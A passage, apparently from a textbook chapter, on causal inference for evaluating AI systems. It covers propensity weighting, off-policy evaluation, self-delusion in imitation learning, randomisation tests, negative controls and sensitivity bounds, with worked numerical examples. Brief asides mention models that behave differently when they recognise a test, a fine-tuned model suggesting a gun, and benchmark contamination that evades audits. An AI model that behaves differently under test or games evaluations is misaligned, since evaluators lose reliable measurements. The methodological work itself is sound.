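The useless monitor seemed to lower the failure rate by 2.4 points because cautious customers chose it. Suppose the developer sees this pattern in 20 regions, with a standard error of 1 point in each and little real variation between them. The pooled estimate is 2.4 points with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. Its 95% interval, from 2.0 to 2.8, is far from the true effect of zero.

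Pooling can even spoil a good estimate. Suppose the developer randomises the monitor in a twenty-first region and finds no effect, again with a standard error of 1 point. If $\omega$ is 0.5 points, then $w_j = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2$, and the model changes the estimate for that region from zero to

$$0.2 \cdot 0 + 0.8 \cdot 2.4 \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

The developer mistakenly treated the regions as exchangeable, even though it knew that only one had random assignment. A better model would include a shared bias of unknown size for the other 20, and the randomised region would then provide evidence about that bias.

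Hierarchical models work well alongside a sound study design. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which one group of novices could use a language model and the other could use only the internet. The analysis pooled the results of five laboratory tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. Pooling made the estimates steadier, but whether the groups were comparable depended on how the researchers had formed them.

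The step from tests to use has the same limits. Luettgau and colleagues want evaluations to predict performance in real deployments, and a hierarchical model can forecast the result for a new task. But if the AI models recognise every task in the data as a test, the forecast in the example will be a reduction of about 9 points, however many such tasks the analyst adds. To learn that the reduction in use is only 2 points, the analyst needs some results from real use and a separate mean for them in the hierarchical model.

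## Interventions chosen by an AI system

An AI system can also decide who gets an intervention. An assistant might choose which users see a safety message or a referral to a counsellor, and a hospital's model might choose which patients get a follow-up call. There is a good argument that these choices are easier to analyse than human ones. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, point out that an algorithm decides using only its input variables. A doctor, by contrast, may react to a patient's pallor even if no record mentions it.

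Let $V_i$ be everything the system received about case $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ the random number it used in choosing. Then $Z_i = g(V_i, \varepsilon_i)$ for some function $g$. Among cases with the same input, only the random number determines who gets the intervention. If that number has nothing to do with the case, then

$$Y_i(z) \perp Z_i \mid V_i,$$

which is ignorability with the full input as the covariate. A user's unrecorded mood may still affect both the input and the outcome, but it can affect the choice only through the input. Two cases with the same input therefore also meet Saarela and colleagues' condition of exchangeability between groups, provided the cases are exchangeable to begin with.

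### Weighting by the logged probabilities

Suppose half of all cases are hard. The intervention cuts the rate of harm from 50% to 40% in hard cases and from 10% to 5% in easy ones, so its average effect is a fall of 7.5 points. The system intervenes in 90% of hard cases and 10% of easy ones. Among 2,000 cases, one would expect these results:

| | With the intervention | Without it |
|---|---|---|
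| Hard | 360 of 900 harmed | 50 of 100 harmed |
| Easy | 5 of 100 harmed | 90 of 900 harmed |
| All | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

In the raw comparison, harm is 22.5 points higher with the intervention. But suppose the log also contains $e_i$, the probability with which the system would intervene in case $i$. The analyst can then divide each outcome by the probability of the choice that the system made:

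$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \left[\frac{Z_i Y_i}{e_i} - \frac{(1-Z_i)\,Y_i}{1-e_i}\right].$$

For the 2,000 cases this gives

$$\frac{360/0.9 + 5/0.1}{2000} - \frac{50/0.1 + 90/0.9}{2000} = 22.5\% - 30\% = -7.5 \text{ points},$$

which is the true effect. The analyst doesn't have to know which cases are hard, or even what the system took as a sign of difficulty. The logged probability is a propensity score, so it is enough on its own. This is a great advantage when the input is a long conversation.

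Weighting reduces precision, because the 100 untreated hard cases have to represent all 1,000 hard cases. The standard error here is about 3.9 points, compared with 2.3 if a fair coin flip had determined every choice.

If the log also records each case's difficulty, the analyst can evaluate a rule that nobody has tried, such as intervening in all hard cases and no easy ones. The analyst uses the treated hard cases and the untreated easy ones, and estimates the rate of harm as $(360/0.9 + 90/0.9)/2000 = 25\%$. Companies use this method, called off-policy evaluation, to compare recommendation systems before releasing them. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that unconfoundedness holds by construction when the company sets the probabilities.

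### What the log has to contain

The argument for ignorability depends on the full input, including the standing instructions, any notes from earlier conversations and any search results. Many logs keep only a summary of this input. Suppose the summary correctly labels 80% of hard cases and 80% of easy cases, and the log lacks the probabilities. An analyst who compares cases with the same label will find that harm is 17.4 points higher with the intervention. Adjusting for the summary removes only about a sixth of the error in this example. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) describes a similar bias in telemedicine, where a patient's text conveys only part of what matters for the treatment.

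A poor summary of the input does not bias the estimate of the average effect if the log contains the intervention probability that the system computed from the full input. That probability can be hard to obtain from a language model. If the model writes out its reasoning before deciding, the probability of the final word may be close to 0 or 1, even though a second run might reach the opposite decision. The probability of the final word would then leave out most of the randomness in the decision.

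The developer can instead rerun the whole process on the stored input. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) proposes rerunning it until the original choice has come up a fixed number of times, say five. On average, the number of runs divided by five equals the weight the analyst needs. An easy case that got the intervention would take about 50 runs. The reruns must use the same model version, prompt and sampling settings as the original, which becomes impossible if the provider withdraws the model. As a check, among cases where 30% of reruns lead to the intervention, about 30% should have received it originally.

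Athey and colleagues' main proposal is a comparison that needs no adjustment for the input. Suppose the system drafts two replies to each user and sends one at random, and the log keeps both. Among users for whom only one draft contains a referral, chance alone determined who got a referral, so a comparison of their outcomes is free of confounding, even by traits that nobody recorded. The analyst has to drop the pairs in which both drafts or neither contain a referral, because users who prompt two referrals probably differ from users who prompt none.

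This comparison measures the effect of replies with referrals as the system writes them. If those replies also tend to be longer and warmer, the estimate includes the effects of length and warmth. That estimate is useful to a developer deciding whether to steer the system towards such replies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the referral.

### Overrides and filters

The system often only recommends a treatment. Narita and Yata distinguish this recommendation from the treatment people actually give, because the argument for ignorability covers only the recommendation.

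Suppose the system recommends the intervention at random in half of all cases. Staff carry out 60% of the recommendations, choosing the cases that look worst to them, and never intervene without one. In the cases they would choose, the intervention cuts harm from 40% to 30%. In the others, harm is 15%. Cases that got the intervention then have a 30% rate of harm and those that didn't have a rate of 25.7%, so it looks harmful. Comparing cases by recommendation gives 24% with one and 30% without. If a recommendation affects harm only through the intervention, the effect in the cases that staff chose to treat is

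$$\frac{24\% - 30\%}{0.6} = -10 \text{ points}.$$

Dawid used this same calculation for the effect of making aspirin available. Narita and Yata applied a more general version to US relief funds for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the government allocated with an eligibility formula. In a naive regression, each additional million dollars appeared to let a hospital take in 5.6 more COVID-19 patients. When Narita and Yata used the formula's eligibility decisions in place of the recommendation, they found little or no effect.

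Sometimes the human decision is ignorable. *Triage Score* (2026) analyses bail decisions by a judge who saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. It treats the judge's decisions as unconfounded, on the ground that the data include all the information the judge had.

Software can override a choice too. Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, requires the log to contain the probability used in the random draw, after any guardrails have been applied. If the system computed a treatment probability of 2% and a guardrail raised it to 10%, an analyst who used 2% would give each such treated case five times its proper weight.

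Other software may remove cases before they reach the system. If a filter blocks 80% of the hard cases, only one in six of the remaining cases is hard, and the average effect across all the remaining cases is a fall of 5.8 points. That figure is correct for the cases the system handled, but the developer can't assume it will hold after removing the filter. Saco also assumes that the system's choices don't affect which cases arrive later. That assumption would be false if users who dislike the safety message took their hard problems elsewhere.

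### When the system learns from outcomes

Developers may retrain the system on the results of its earlier choices, so its probabilities change over time. Each choice is still ignorable given the input and the earlier records, but the analyst must use the probability from the time of the choice, not the current version's. Standard confidence intervals also assume that the variance of the estimate settles to a fixed value, which may not happen if the system keeps reacting to noisy results. Saco proves that an interval based on the variation that actually occurred is still valid in large samples. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the analyst set the number of cases in advance and use only earlier cases to fit any model that predicts outcomes.

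An agent that makes many choices within one task raises a harder problem. In Jajoo (2026), *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, every choice is ignorable and every option always has a probability of at least 1/6, yet the log can be almost useless. An agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue, or pass through a gate that puts it in a known corridor. The analyst wants to evaluate a policy of always continuing, which depends on where the first step leads. Passing through any gate erases that information, so only episodes without a gate help. With $H$ stages, their share is

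$$\tfrac13 \left(\tfrac23\right)^{H-2}.$$

Having a 90% chance of getting the right answer takes 43 episodes when there are four stages, but 143,982 when there are 24. Random choices at every step therefore don't guarantee that a log contains useful evidence about a whole course of action.

### Choices without a random draw

Many systems take the option with the highest score. Ignorability then holds trivially because the input determines the choice. But positivity fails, so the log contains no evidence about what the other option would have done in the same kind of case. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) discusses this problem in online advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins and the other advertisements have no chance of appearing.

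Dropping cases in which one option had almost no chance of being chosen makes estimates more stable, but, as *DOLCE* (2025) points out, it usually changes the population under study. The developer may care most about the dropped cases.

Narita and Yata use the remaining variation in the same way that the tokeniser study uses its vocabulary cutoff. If the system intervenes whenever a risk score exceeds 0.7, comparing cases that score 0.69 and 0.71 estimates the effect near the threshold, but gives no direct evidence about a case that scores 0.95.

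The more reliable solution is to build in some randomness. In the example of the 2,000 cases, leaving 10% of the hard cases untreated leads to about ten more people being harmed than treating them all, which is a serious drawback if the harm is grave. But the randomness can be concentrated on the most promising options. In a simulation by Douglas, Persson and Provost with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 observations spread over the ten most promising ones were as informative about a similar policy as 100,000 spread over all of them.

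### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

Suppose that staff, not the system, had made the 2,000 choices, and that they could see which cases were hard but didn't record this. A developer trains a model on these records, and it correctly learns that harm follows in 36.5% of cases with the intervention and 14% without. The developer then lets the model choose the option with the lower predicted rate of harm, so it never intervenes. Harm will then follow in 30% of cases, although intervening in every case would have reduced this to 22.5%.

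When staff intervened, there was a 90% chance that the case was hard, but when the model intervenes without having seen the difficulty, the chance is still 50%. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call it self-delusion when a model treats its own action as evidence about something it hasn't seen. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and a model learns from an expert who knows which is which. The model then picks a box at random and is certain it will find the prize, because the expert always did.

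Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what the model observes afterwards. After watching an expert, the model should update its beliefs according to the first formula, and after acting itself, according to the second:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\theta \mid a, o) &\propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \\
P(\theta \mid do(a), o) &\propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).
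\end{aligned}$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ represents the evidence about $\theta$ in the expert's choice, as with the informed player at the two-armed machine, but the model's own choice provides no such evidence.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run, a model that used the first formula pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds. Each loss should have divided the odds that this arm was the best, compared with any other, by three. But the model also multiplied those odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$ because it treated its own pull as if the expert had chosen it, so each loss doubled the odds. With the second formula, the model tried more arms and came to favour the best one.

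To prevent the error, Ortega and colleagues let the model act during training and then asked the expert what the right action would have been. This requires an expert who is available and can see the hidden fact. They offered no general solution for training on past records alone, but expected the error to be negligible where the model's observations reveal the hidden fact. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) similarly concludes that the error is large when most of the evidence comes from the expert's choices and small when most of it comes from how the environment responds.

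In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues tested the five-armed problem over 2,000 rounds. In some settings, models trained only on the expert's records kept repeating their first choice and did no better than chance. A slight change in the feedback noise could determine whether these models succeeded or failed. Models trained through interaction matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

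Later work showed that the expert isn't always necessary. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results eliminates the delusion. They suggest that the same error could explain why a language model that guesses a paper's author then treats the guess as fact.

Retraining works because the model's actions depend only on its input and chance, which is also why the logged choices were ignorable. If the model intervened at random in half of all cases, harm would follow in 22.5% of the cases with the intervention and 30% of those without, and the model would learn to intervene from these records. But its choices have to be kept separate from those of the staff, who knew more. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a model on a general web corpus that includes its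 own text will only confirm its delusions.

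## Testing the assumption and measuring how much it matters

Records can provide evidence against de Finetti exchangeability. If ten training runs are exchangeable and three of them fail, all $\binom{10}{3} = 120$ placements of the failures are equally probable, so the chance that the failures are the last three runs is 1/120, or 0.8%. A developer who planned beforehand to check for failures bunched at the end, and then finds that the last three runs failed, has good reason to suspect a trend.

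In a deployment, results arrive one at a time, and the developer may want to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) develops tests that allow this for yes-or-no outcomes. In each test, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and makes bets that yield no profit on average if the sequence is exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1/20, so reaching it is evidence against exchangeability. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if the bets can depend on the full data, the only bets that are fair under exchangeability never change the gambler's fortune. Its method is therefore to bet on p-values that measure how unusual each new result is compared with the earlier ones.

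Researchers also use exchangeability to test whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's questions. A model that was not trained on them should generally not assign a higher probability to their published order than to a shuffled one. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) recommends this test, developed by Oren and colleagues, for positive proof of such exposure.

None of these tests can detect confounding. Models A and B both generate independent draws from the same distribution, so both would pass equally often.

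### Randomisation tests

If the developer assigned the treatment at random, a simple test can be used to check for any effect. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea in 1935 with the example of a lady who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) explains the argument. The experimenter prepares four cups each way and presents all eight in random order. There are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ possible orders, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1/70 chance of picking out all four milk-first cups. The chance of getting at least three right is 17/70, or 24%, so three right would be weak evidence that she can taste the difference. These probabilities hold even if the lady has a favourite pattern of guesses, because the experimenter drew the order at random.

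Now suppose a developer draws four of eight training runs at random for a safety intervention, and gets these failure rates:

| | Failure rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Treated runs | 12%, 19%, 22%, 27% | 20% |
| Untreated runs | 24%, 28%, 30%, 38% | 30% |

The test starts from the sharp null hypothesis, which is that the intervention made no difference to any run. *Pair-switching rerandomization* (2021) explains that this hypothesis fills in all the missing potential outcomes. For example, the run that failed 12% of the time with the intervention would also have failed 12% of the time without it. The developer can therefore work out what each of the 70 possible draws would have shown. The treated runs average 20% or less in only two of them, so the one-sided p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles it to 5.7%.

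With four runs in each group, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 1.4%, which requires every treated run to do better than every untreated one. With three runs in each group there are only 20 possible assignments, so the p-value can't fall below 5%, however large the effect and however many prompts each model answers. The test must count only the assignments that the developer's procedure could have produced. If the developer made two branches from each of four base models and tossed a coin to decide which branch in each pair to treat, there were only $2^4 = 16$ possible assignments and the minimum is 6.25%, even though this design has a smaller standard error.

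The argument requires only that the 70 draws were equally probable. The runs don't have to be exchangeable in de Finetti's sense. For example, the developer may know that one of them had a spike in its training loss and expect it to do badly.

*What is a randomization test?* (2022) stresses that randomisation is a physical act, while permutation is a step in an algorithm. Anyone can shuffle the treatment labels in a data set, even if nobody randomised the treatment. Suppose that in model B, where staff tended to give a useless instruction to easy conversations, 100 of 500 treated conversations and 200 of 500 untreated ones fail. Shuffling the labels gives a p-value below one in a billion. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that outcomes are exchangeable across the two groups, but the staff's choices produced the whole difference. Hemerik and Goeman describe another of Fisher's examples,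 which compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. A small p-value there would suggest that the two populations differ in height, but not that moving to France changes a man's height.

### Balance checks

Without random assignment, the developer has to assume ignorability. Ordinary records can't be used to test this assumption because, as Dawid pointed out, everyone in them got the treatment intended for them. Other evidence can still count against it.

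The simplest check is to compare the groups before the intervention. Suppose the user's opening message triggers an automatic warning in 30% of hard conversations and 10% of easy ones, and staff decide afterwards whether to use the instruction. In model B, warnings then occur in 15% of treated conversations and 25% of untreated ones. The instruction can't have caused this gap, so the groups differed from the start. If the warning were equally common in hard and easy conversations, the check would show no gap, but the confounding would be just as bad.

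Small experiments can also miss a serious imbalance. Suppose four runs average a 28% failure rate before receiving an intervention, and four runs that don't receive it average 34% over the same period. With a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, this difference is only 1.4 standard errors, but it could account for more than half of a 10-point improvement.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a balance check to tests of whether a model was trained on particular texts. These tests compare the model's internal activations on the suspect texts with its activations on other texts, but the two sets may differ in style or subject regardless of training. The check uses a separate classifier that tries to tell the sets apart without access to the model. On code and encyclopedia text from one large collection, its accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about the same as guessing. On another widely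 used data set it was 86%, so the paper rules out a verdict there. The paper calls sets exchangeable when accuracy is near 50%, which slightly overstates the result, since a better classifier might still find a difference.

### Placebo interventions

A placebo intervention resembles the real one but lacks the ingredient expected to cause the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein used secure code as a placebo for insecure code because fine-tuning on almost any narrow task can make a model somewhat less safe. They measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the two fine-tuned models, which subtracts the damage common to both kinds of training. In one case, the model trained on secure code completed a sentence about a friend with advice to end the friendship, while the model trained on insecure code suggested confronting the person with a gun.

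Researchers who alter a model's internal activations can use random changes as a placebo. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) adds a vector to the activations to change the language of a model's output, then repeats the experiment with random vectors of the same length. If only the chosen vector changes the language, the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

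*SafeEvo* (2026) applied safety training to a selected circuit, a small part of a model's network, and compared the results with the same training on random parts of equal width. On a Llama model, 8.8% of attacks succeeded in the worst of four runs on the selected circuit, compared with 11.3% in the best of 18 runs on random parts. Because the four runs share one circuit, they count as one result when judging how the circuit was selected. If each of the 18 random runs used a different part, a circuit picked blindly could do this well up to one time in 19, rather than the one time in 7,315 calculated by treating all 22 runs as independent.

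A placebo can reveal confounding only if it is assigned in the same way as the treatment. If the staff in model B had sometimes added a meaningless sentence, choosing the conversations as they did for the instruction, the sentence would also have seemed to cut failures by 20 points, which would have exposed the bias. If a coin toss had decided which conversations got the sentence, the sentence would correctly have appeared to have no effect, and the developer would have learned nothing about how the staff chose. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses the term "negative exposure" for a treatment that has a known effect and the same confounding as the treatment being studied. For example, to study whether smoking during pregnancy harms the child, researchers also look at the father's smoking. If the father's smoking is associated with the child's health as strongly as the mother's,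 something other than exposure in the womb is probably responsible.

### Outcomes that the intervention cannot affect

One can instead keep the treatment and repeat the analysis with an outcome that the treatment is known not to affect, then check whether the estimate is close to zero (*The State of Applied Econometrics*, 2016). Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative-control outcome. In 2006, Jackson and colleagues found that influenza vaccination seemed to protect people even more before the influenza season than during it. The vaccine could hardly have caused the preseason difference, so healthier people were probably more likely to get vaccinated.

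According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a valid negative control must be unaffected by the treatment and must share the sources of bias that worry the researcher. Early work on smoking and lung cancer used deaths in car accidents as a control. This control gave weak evidence against Fisher's suggestion that a gene causes both smoking and cancer, because such a gene probably wouldn't affect car accidents.

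*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to experiments in which language models play the users. A researcher might tell a model to act as a 30-year-old man and have it talk to two versions of a health coach. Both coaches meet the same persona, but they can end up with different users, because the model reads the coach's messages before it invents the details the persona leaves out. If one coach uses technical language about exercise, the simulated man may become a serious athlete, who may be harder to please.

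To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about fixed traits such as race, which a conversation can't change in a real person. If 30% report a trait after talking to one coach and 40% after talking to the other, the distributions differ by 10 points. They found evidence of such drift in several major model families. Specifying more persona traits in advance reduced the bias if those traits were relevant to the experiment, but adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse. They warn that a control only weakly related to the drifting traits makes the bias look smaller than it is.

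Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, add that two biases can cancel in the control without cancelling in the main comparison, and that measurement error can make a control fail even without confounding. No finite sample can prove that the control association is exactly zero. Bots and colleagues therefore advise researchers to decide in advance what will count as a null result.

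Opoku and Banahene compare a model's score on published benchmark questions with its score on private rewrites, since a model that had memorised the published wording should do better on it. In one check, they take questions that were never public, randomly label one version of each question "original" and repeat the calculation. The average gap over all possible labellings is zero by construction, so the check can reveal errors in the code but, as they point out, doesn't show that a real original is exchangeable with a rewrite.

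They also tested the audit on known contamination by deliberately training four models on some of the questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the trained wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases would reveal only the 6-point difference, so a model can pass this audit even if its training data contained the benchmark.

### How much bias a hidden factor can cause

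Since no check can establish ignorability, it is useful to calculate how wrong the estimate would be without it. Suppose a hidden yes-or-no factor $U$ changes the failure rate by $\gamma$, with or without the treatment, and that treatment would be ignorable if $U$ were on record. If the treatment changes every unit's failure rate by $\tau$, the observed gap between treated and untreated units is

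$$D = \tau + \gamma\,[\Pr(U=1 \mid Z=1) - \Pr(U=1 \mid Z=0)].$$

The bias is the factor's effect on the outcome times the difference in its frequency between the groups. In model B, $U$ is difficulty. Hard conversations fail 40 points more often than easy ones, and they make up 25% of the treated group and 75% of the untreated one, so the bias is

$$0.4 \cdot (0.25 - 0.75) = 0.4 \cdot (-0.5) = -0.2,$$

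which is the whole 20-point difference. *Why Does Parental Divorce Lower Children’s Educational Attainment?* uses the same formula, subtracting the bias that a hidden factor of a given strength would create from the estimated effect of divorce.

The developer can try different values without knowing what the factor is:

| Difference in frequency | Effect if $\gamma$ is 20 points | Effect if $\gamma$ is 40 points |
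|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 points | −20 points |
| −0.1 | −18 points | −16 points |
| −0.25 | −15 points | −10 points |
| −0.5 | −10 points | 0 points |

Neither part of the product can exceed 1 in size, so to explain away a 20-point gap, both must be at least 0.2, and the larger must be at least $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. A factor that changes the failure rate by 15 points can't explain the whole gap, however unevenly the staff distributed it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* traces the formula to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, who were answering Fisher's argument about smoking. It also notes that these limits are looser if the factor can take more than two values.

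The formula also shows why a negative control can mislead. If difficulty changed the control outcome by only 2 points, the control would show a gap of 1 point in model B, even though the bias in the main comparison was 20 points.

For ratios of risks, Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a summary called the *E-value* in 2017. If one group's risk is $R$ times the other's, a hidden factor can fully explain this only if at least one of its own risk ratios, with treatment or with outcome, is as large as

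$$R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

In a large American study of smoking and lung cancer, the risk ratio $R$ was 10.7 and the E-value was about 21. Untreated conversations fail twice as often as treated ones, so their E-value is 3.4. In model B, difficulty exceeds that value, because hard conversations fail five times as often as easy ones. Critics correctly object that the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio. Whether 3.4 is reassuring depends on what the developer knows about the staff and the conversations.

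### Bounds without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 what the data imply if one assumes nothing about how units got their treatment. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains, the method splits each average potential outcome into a part the records reveal and a part they don't. Treated failures make up 10% of all conversations and untreated failures 20%. If $q_1$ is the share of the untreated half that would have failed with the instruction, and $q_0$ the share of the treated half that would have failed without it, the effect is

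$$(0.1 + 0.5\,q_1) - (0.2 + 0.5\,q_0) = -0.1 + 0.5\,(q_1 - q_0).$$

Since $q_1$ and $q_0$ can each be anything from 0 to 1, this gives the same bounds of −60 and +40 points as Pearl's inequality.

For yes-or-no outcomes, this range is always 100 percentage points wide, half the width possible before seeing any data. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that the range always includes zero, so these bounds can never establish that a treatment has an effect.

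A limited assumption about the groups gives a narrower range. If the developer is confident that the two groups' failure rates would differ by at most $k$ points under the same treatment, then $q_1$ is within $k$ points of 20%, $q_0$ is within $k$ points of 40%, and the effect lies between $-20-k$ and $-20+k$. With $k = 10$, the instruction reduces the failure rate by 10 to 30 points. The developer can conclude that the instruction helps as long as $k$ is below 20. In model B, $k$ is exactly 20.

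A rewritten question may be harder than the original, so Opoku and Banahene estimate the normal gap between wordings from questions that were never public. They assume that the normal gap on the real benchmark differs from this one by at most $\rho$, and report their conclusion for a range of values of $\rho$ fixed in advance. Suppose the published wording has an advantage of 2 to 8 points and the never-public questions show a gap of −1 to 3. With $\rho = 2$, the advantage due to exposure is between $2 - 3 - 2 = -3$ and $8 + 1 + 2 = 11$ points.

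### A prior on the bias

Bounds don't show whether a bias of 19 points is less plausible than a bias of 1 point. A Bayesian can instead put a prior distribution on the bias. *Stress-Testing Assumptions* (2026) explains that assuming no unmeasured confounding means putting all the prior probability on zero for at least one of the parameters that describe the hidden factor.

Suppose the prior for the bias is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that the developer has no strong prior opinion about the effect. If the observed gap $D$ has standard error $e$, the posterior for the effect has

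$$\text{mean } D - m \quad \text{and standard deviation } \sqrt{e^2 + s^2}.$$

More conversations reduce $e$ but leave $s$ unchanged, since the records reveal only the sum of effect and bias. With $D = -20$ and $m = 0$, the 95% intervals are:

| Conversations | Assuming no bias | With $s = 5$ points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −25.5 to −14.5 | −31.3 to −8.7 |
| 10,000 | −21.8 to −18.2 | −30.0 to −10.0 |
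| 1,000,000 | −20.2 to −19.8 | −29.8 to −10.2 |

The thousandfold increase in data makes the first interval about 30 times narrower but hardly changes the second.

*A Practical Introduction to Bayesian Estimation of Causal Effects* (2020) points out that a prior centred on zero only widens the posterior, while one that favours a direction also shifts it. A developer who suspects the staff favoured easy conversations might set $m = -10$. With $s = 5$ and unlimited data, the interval then runs from −19.8 to −0.2.

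Only a different kind of data can reduce uncertainty about the bias. *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion* (2026) combines observational records with a randomised trial. Both sources estimate the same effect, but only the records are confounded, so the bias is identifiable. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* likewise supplements a large usage log with a small randomised experiment to evaluate language models.

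Suppose model B is true and the developer randomises the instruction in 2,000 new conversations. If 29% fail with it and 31% without it, the trial estimates an effect of −2 points with a standard error of 2.05. Combining this with unlimited old records and the prior with $m = 0$ and $s = 5$ gives

$$\frac{-20/5^2 - 2/2.05^2}{1/5^2 + 1/2.05^2} \approx -4.6 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval runs from −8.3 to −0.9 and misses the true effect of zero, because the prior gave almost no probability to a bias as large as 20 points. With $s = 15$, the estimate is −2.3 and the interval runs from −6.3 to 1.6. A developer who is too confident in the staff's choices can therefore do worse by adding a million old records than by using the trial alone.
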